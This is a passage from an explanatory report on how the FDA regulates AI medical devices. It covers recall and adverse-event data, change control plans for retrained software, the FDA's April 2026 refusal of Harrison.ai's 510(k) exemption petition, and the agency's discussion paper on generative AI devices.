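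The FDA can sometimes review a device adequately without a clinical study. For example, laboratory tests may be enough when a scanner gets a neural network that removes noise from images. A vague summary doesn't prove that the agency lacked data either, because outsiders never see the maker's full submission. Abulibdeh's team accepts that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. But that lack is still a problem for hospitals, which have to choose between products without seeing the submissions.

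### Adverse events and recalls

The FDA has received few reports of harm from AI devices. In November 2024, its public database held 489 adverse event reports for the 691 AI devices the agency had authorized by July 2023. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, and involved only 36 devices. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the event, let alone that its AI did.

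Makers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times. An FDA recall can be a software fix or a warning to users, and need not take the product off the market. Some recalls had nothing to do with AI, such as those for a battery that ran low, a probe handle that could crack, and grease in a scanner that left marks on images of the head. Others were for ordinary software faults, such as flipped images or a scan that opened under the wrong patient's name. One recall was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, which is closer to what critics of 510(k) fear.

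Two later counts give similar recall rates. Windecker and colleagues found that 43 of their 903 devices (4.8 percent) had been recalled, after a median of 1.2 years. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3 percent).

Lee and colleagues also report that 43 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison is slightly biased against AI devices, because many are too new to have had a late recall. Allowing for device age, the researchers estimated that about 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, and a further 3.1 percent over the next two years combined. The risk therefore still seems highest in the first year, as one would expect if testing before sale had missed some faults.

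Better testing might then prevent recalls, and Lee and colleagues found some support for this. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose public documents reported no clinical validation, but the analysis didn't account for whether a device included hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined Windecker's 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found that makers had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of those that were software alone.

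Scanners have more parts that can fail than software does, and a new scanner model may not need a clinical study. Scanners could therefore create a link between missing studies and recalls even if studies don't prevent recalls. They may also explain why publicly traded companies, which include the big scanner makers, had 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' data but 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues instead suggest that pressure from investors explains the difference.

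After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other differences, little of the link remained. They estimated that devices whose documents didn't say whether there had been a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with one. The plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be large or nothing at all. They also adjusted for problems that came to light after clearance. If weak testing causes those problems and the problems cause recalls, that adjustment hides part of the effect.

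### The lack of a comparison group

Nearly all AI devices came through 510(k), which leaves few on other routes to compare them with. Even a firm link between weak evidence and recalls therefore wouldn't show that AI devices would do better on another route. In Windecker and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 42 of 877 devices cleared by 510(k), none of 22 granted De Novo and one of two approved by PMA.

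The absence of recalls among the 22 De Novo devices is only weak evidence that this route is safer. At the 510(k) rate, one would expect about one recall among 22 devices, and there would be none about a third of the time. The PMA figure is even less useful because, taken literally, it would make the strictest route ten times as risky as 510(k).

AI devices have lower recall rates than surgical and implanted devices cleared through 510(k), but the comparison isn't fair because most AI devices are software that never touches the patient.

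A low recall rate could mean that the devices are safe, or that their errors go unnoticed. Ren and colleagues' data give some reason to suspect the second. They searched the FDA's database and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found 25 devices with a European notice but no matching report in the FDA's database, and only 16 with both. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. Some of these gaps must exist because devices are hard to match by name, and a maker can discover a fault before any user complains. But it seems that serious faults often don't appear in the reports, and a tumour that the software missed is even less likely to appear.

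## Devices that change after clearance: keep, loosen or replace the route

A 510(k) clearance covers the version of a device that the FDA reviewed, but the maker of an AI device can later retrain its software on new data and send the update to every hospital at once.

Locked software gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version, while continuously learning software adjusts itself as it handles new cases. If two hospitals install the same continuously learning program, their copies could behave differently a year later. In comments to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) said that many AI models have to stay locked after authorization.

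A locked program can still become less accurate when hospitals replace their scanners, imaging settings change or different patients come in. The National Center for Health Research (2026), a nonprofit think tank, makes this point in *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* and adds that the decline can be hard to detect. RSNA says that banning controlled updates may itself increase the risk to patients.

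### When a change needs a new 510(k)

A maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The maker initially decides whether a change requires one. If it decides that a change does not, it records its reasoning and releases the new version. Retraining can easily require a new 510(k), because it is usually meant to change how well the program performs.

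At the 2024 median of 151 days per 510(k), a company that retrained its program twice a year and filed each time would have a version under review for about 300 days of the year. During those reviews, hospitals would keep using the older version, even if the company already knew how to correct one of its weaknesses. Some changes to a company's own device qualify for a quicker "special" 510(k), so the delay can be shorter.

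### Change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA authorized the first plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) for a change that follows its plan. The FDA may clear a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

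In a webinar for manufacturers, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff described the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the maker expects afterwards. It also specifies whether updates will be automatic, and whether every site will get the same ones.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
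- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and together with the others.

The webinar slides *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025) list sequestering test cases among the things a protocol should address. This matters when a company retrains its program repeatedly. If the company keeps testing on the same cases, it will eventually tune the program to them, and the scores will rise whether or not the program has improved.

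The FDA names three kinds of change that suit a plan for an AI device. A maker can improve performance by retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, make the program work with new sources of input, such as another company's scanner, or seek authorization for a subgroup of the original patients after retraining on more data from that subgroup. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and normally within its specific indications too. A plan could in principle cover a program that learns by itself, because the FDA does not rule out automatic updates, but it suggests that makers set clear limits on how far such updates can go.

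The webinar's worked example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time and is packaged with an imaging drug. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the software to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. (Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a program correctly leaves unmarked.) The retrained version processes images 20 percent faster, and its accuracy in tests is statistically equivalent to the original's. The maker can release it without a submission and only has to document the change. Next, the maker wants to sell a version for a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't cover dosing, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the maker must file again.

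Plans also limit predicate creep. The impact assessment has to compare each changed version with the original, so small losses can't build up unnoticed as they might along a chain of separate 510(k)s. The law also lets other makers use only the originally authorized version as a predicate. A competitor's device therefore has to match the original even if retraining has since made the program slightly worse, but it doesn't have to match any improvements. If a program finds 85 percent of tumours when the FDA clears it and 92 percent after two years of retraining, the competitor still only has to match the 85 percent.

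Almarie and colleagues found predetermined change control plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices in their 2024 sample, or one in six. The share may have grown since, because the FDA finalized its guidance on plans for AI devices only in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. But plans are optional, and in February 2026 RSNA still described their use as inconsistent. They also help only companies that know in advance what they will want to change.

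### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA for something much broader. Its petition would have exempted makers of triage software, CADe, CADx and CADe/x from 510(k) if they already had a relevant clearance. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a maker of triage software would have needed an earlier triage clearance. For the other three types, a clearance for any one of them would have been enough. For example, a company with a clearance for software that marks nodules on chest X-rays could have started selling a program to diagnose breast cancer without a 510(k).

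| Change to a cleared program | No plan | A plan that covers the change | Harrison.ai's petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining that significantly alters accuracy | New 510(k) | No new 510(k) | No new 510(k) |
| Images from another company's scanner | New 510(k) if the effect could be significant | No new 510(k) | No new 510(k) |
| A new disease or organ | New 510(k) | Generally unsuitable for a plan | No new 510(k) within the four types |

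The petition would have kept the existing special controls. The maker of the breast program would still have had to show that readers do better with it, but the FDA would not have checked the study before the program went on sale. According to the American College of Radiology's comments (2026), makers would also have had new duties to monitor performance after sale, let users export the program's results, and sell only to sites that train their staff on the device.

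The history of Transpara suggests that special controls protect patients more than comparison with a predicate does. If so, a company that has met the controls once could arguably meet them again without an FDA review each time.

Harrison.ai makes a more practical case in its blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, published after the refusal. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray looks for everything at once, and the company says a comprehensive program can check for more than 100 findings. Its nine US clearances cover 13 findings. At that rate, 100 findings would take about 70 clearances and some $2 million in standard fees, before the cost of any studies. A maker can put several findings in one submission, so the real number of clearances could be much lower. Harrison.ai also says the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that AI helps with only about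 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks there.

510(k) is probably not the main reason for that low figure. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so hospitals have plenty to choose from. But Harrison.ai's complaint is about comprehensive programs, and having many narrow ones doesn't resolve it.

### The FDA's refusal

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the end of the 180-day period after which the law would have treated an unanswered petition as granted. The agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that it had no legal power to grant it, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

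The main argument was about what an earlier clearance proves. A clearance shows that one device was equivalent to one predicate. The FDA said that this doesn't mean the manufacturer is proficient at developing such devices, and that a company may hold a clearance without experience of how the product was made. Skill at one task also may not carry over to another, because each task needs its own test cases and its own way of establishing which patients have the disease.

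The agency supported this with its own records, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It looked at every 510(k) it had cleared under one CAD product code over several years and found that it had put all of them on hold before clearance, in each case partly because of problems with the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the makers already had a CAD authorization.

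Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. If even experienced companies never get through without a hold, it says, the FDA's expectations "merit a closer look". The record isn't enough to tell who is right, because a hold might lead a maker to correct a serious weakness or only to rewrite a report. It would help to know how often makers drop findings or narrow their claims in response to reviewers, a statistic Harrison.ai suggests. It suspects that these changes keep useful tools off the market, but they could equally mean that reviewers are stopping claims the evidence doesn't support.

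Even on Harrison.ai's reading, the holds count against its petition, because they show that companies with an earlier clearance often disagree with the FDA about what counts as adequate testing. If the FDA's standard is too strict, the remedy is to change it. The petition would have kept the standard and let each company decide whether its testing met it.

The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change had made a program less safe. One of the FDA's criteria for an exemption is whether users can detect harmful changes before they hurt anyone. In breast screening, a radiologist often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency added that makers would have assessed their own risks and written their own monitoring plans, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate them.

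The FDA suggested that makers use change control plans to achieve some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replies that the plans don't solve its main problem, which seems right. Makers can use a plan to improve a program's performance on the findings it already covers, but generally not to add new diseases, which a comprehensive program needs.

### What radiologists and researchers told the FDA

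Most of the 48 comments on the petition opposed it. RSNA argued that success with one product is weak evidence about the next, since a model for mammograms may be no use for lung nodules. It also warned that AI failures can go unnoticed. RSNA still wants the FDA to change the present system by making change control plans compulsory, requiring a version history for every program, and letting radiologists as well as makers report when performance slips.

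The American College of Radiology neither supported nor opposed the petition outright, but made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it. Some would have narrowed the exemption a great deal. The College argued, for example, that a clearance for flat chest X-rays shouldn't exempt a program for three-dimensional chest CT. It feared that companies would otherwise get an easy clearance just to qualify for the exemption on harder products. It also pointed out that exempt devices would have no 510(k) summary, the public's main source of information about a device. Its members worried that the exemption would shift the work of checking devices onto radiology practices, which get no dedicated payment for it.

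The College also wanted makers of exempt devices to take part in an independent national registry that compares performance across hospitals. It has an interest in the idea, since it runs such a registry and cites it as an example, but its reason is a good one. When radiologists disagree with a program, they usually just write their own conclusion in the patient's report, and the FDA never hears about the disagreement. Any proposal that relies on monitoring after sale has to account for these unreported disagreements.

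Reader studies are slow and expensive, and Harrison.ai supports a suggestion that tests of the program alone should be the main evidence. The College partly agrees, saying that the FDA could consider this if the software is restricted to people qualified to read the images without help. But the National Center for Health Research cites a large study of older CADe software for mammograms, which found that the software didn't improve sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers found, and that some radiologists missed more cancers when they used it. These radiologists were qualified, so their training was not enough to make the software useful. A test without readers could not have predicted this, and a reader study on stored cases might not have either.

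### The discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. The paper outlines a way to assess devices by what they do and how well they do it. This approach could work without a predicate, though the paper does not propose abolishing 510(k).

Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper sorts risk along two axes. The first is what the program does, which ranges from only providing information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if the output were wrong. A program that explains a common test result to a patient would be near the bottom of both axes, and one that changes drug doses by itself would be near the top. Covington notes that the paper doesn't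 connect these risk levels to the existing classes I to III or specify how much evidence each level would need.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that, for review before sale, the FDA is considering a competency assessment that borrows from how hospitals evaluate and credential doctors. The AI program would first take benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the program on past patients' data, running it in the background of a clinic without affecting care, or carrying out a prospective study. Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, considers this mostly a new name for testing that makers already do. She also points out that makers have to set their pass marks before testing, and that the paper doesn't discuss how to do that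 for a program whose answers vary.

Harrison.ai's petition would have treated a company as qualified based on one product. A competency assessment examines the product itself, so it avoids the FDA's main objection to the petition. But a doctor's exam results are informative partly because they suggest how good the doctor is at skills the exam didn't test. That inference is much less safe for a program that may do well on one kind of case and badly on a similar one.

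The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this before, in guidance on other devices, but has been reluctant to do it. Its refusal in April, when it cited the limits of monitoring, is consistent with that reluctance.

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page that introduces the paper, explicitly leaves open whether current law allows any of this. Lenz thinks the ideas for review before sale fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new powers. RSNA had already suggested in February that Congress consider giving the FDA explicit authority over continuous monitoring. None of this is likely to happen quickly. Covington notes that in 2019 the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices that change,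 and the main guidance came years later.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to keep software that isn't legally a medical device out of the framework. It warns that a system that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its members include both device makers and companies that supply the underlying models.

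### General-purpose models and intended use

A 510(k) review depends on a defined intended use so that the FDA can compare the new device's purpose with its predicate's. A foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, has no single intended use. A manufacturer can define one by building a narrower product on top of the model.

Some companies appear to have done this already. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* uses press releases and research papers to link several authorized devices to foundation models. One is DeepHealth's Saige-Dx, which the FDA cleared in August 2025. DeepHealth has announced a partnership to build on another company's foundation model, but that doesn't prove the cleared version contains it, and the device's public summary describes the technology only in general terms. Aidoc's 2026 clearance for foundation-model software is a clearer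 case. Aidoc had to state what the product was for and show equivalence for that use, and the clearance doesn't cover anything else the model might be able to do.

Narrowing a device's purpose is fairly easy when its output is a score or an alert, but harder when it writes free text. Software that drafts a full report on any chest scan may mention hundreds of conditions, and a label that limits its purpose won't stop it from mentioning others. If no predicate exists, the maker could still use De Novo under current law. But someone would have to decide how many of those conditions to test and how thoroughly, which is much the same problem Harrison.ai has with its 100 findings.

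The FDA has had little chance to try this out. In September 2026 no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

Foundation models also make changes harder to control. A device maker often gets the model from another company, which may update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. A change control plan covers changes that the device maker has planned and tested, so it would not cover an unexpected update from a supplier. One question in the discussion paper is what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. The paper also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, which device makers could cite with permission. Such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, and each device maker would still have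 to show that its own product is safe and effective.
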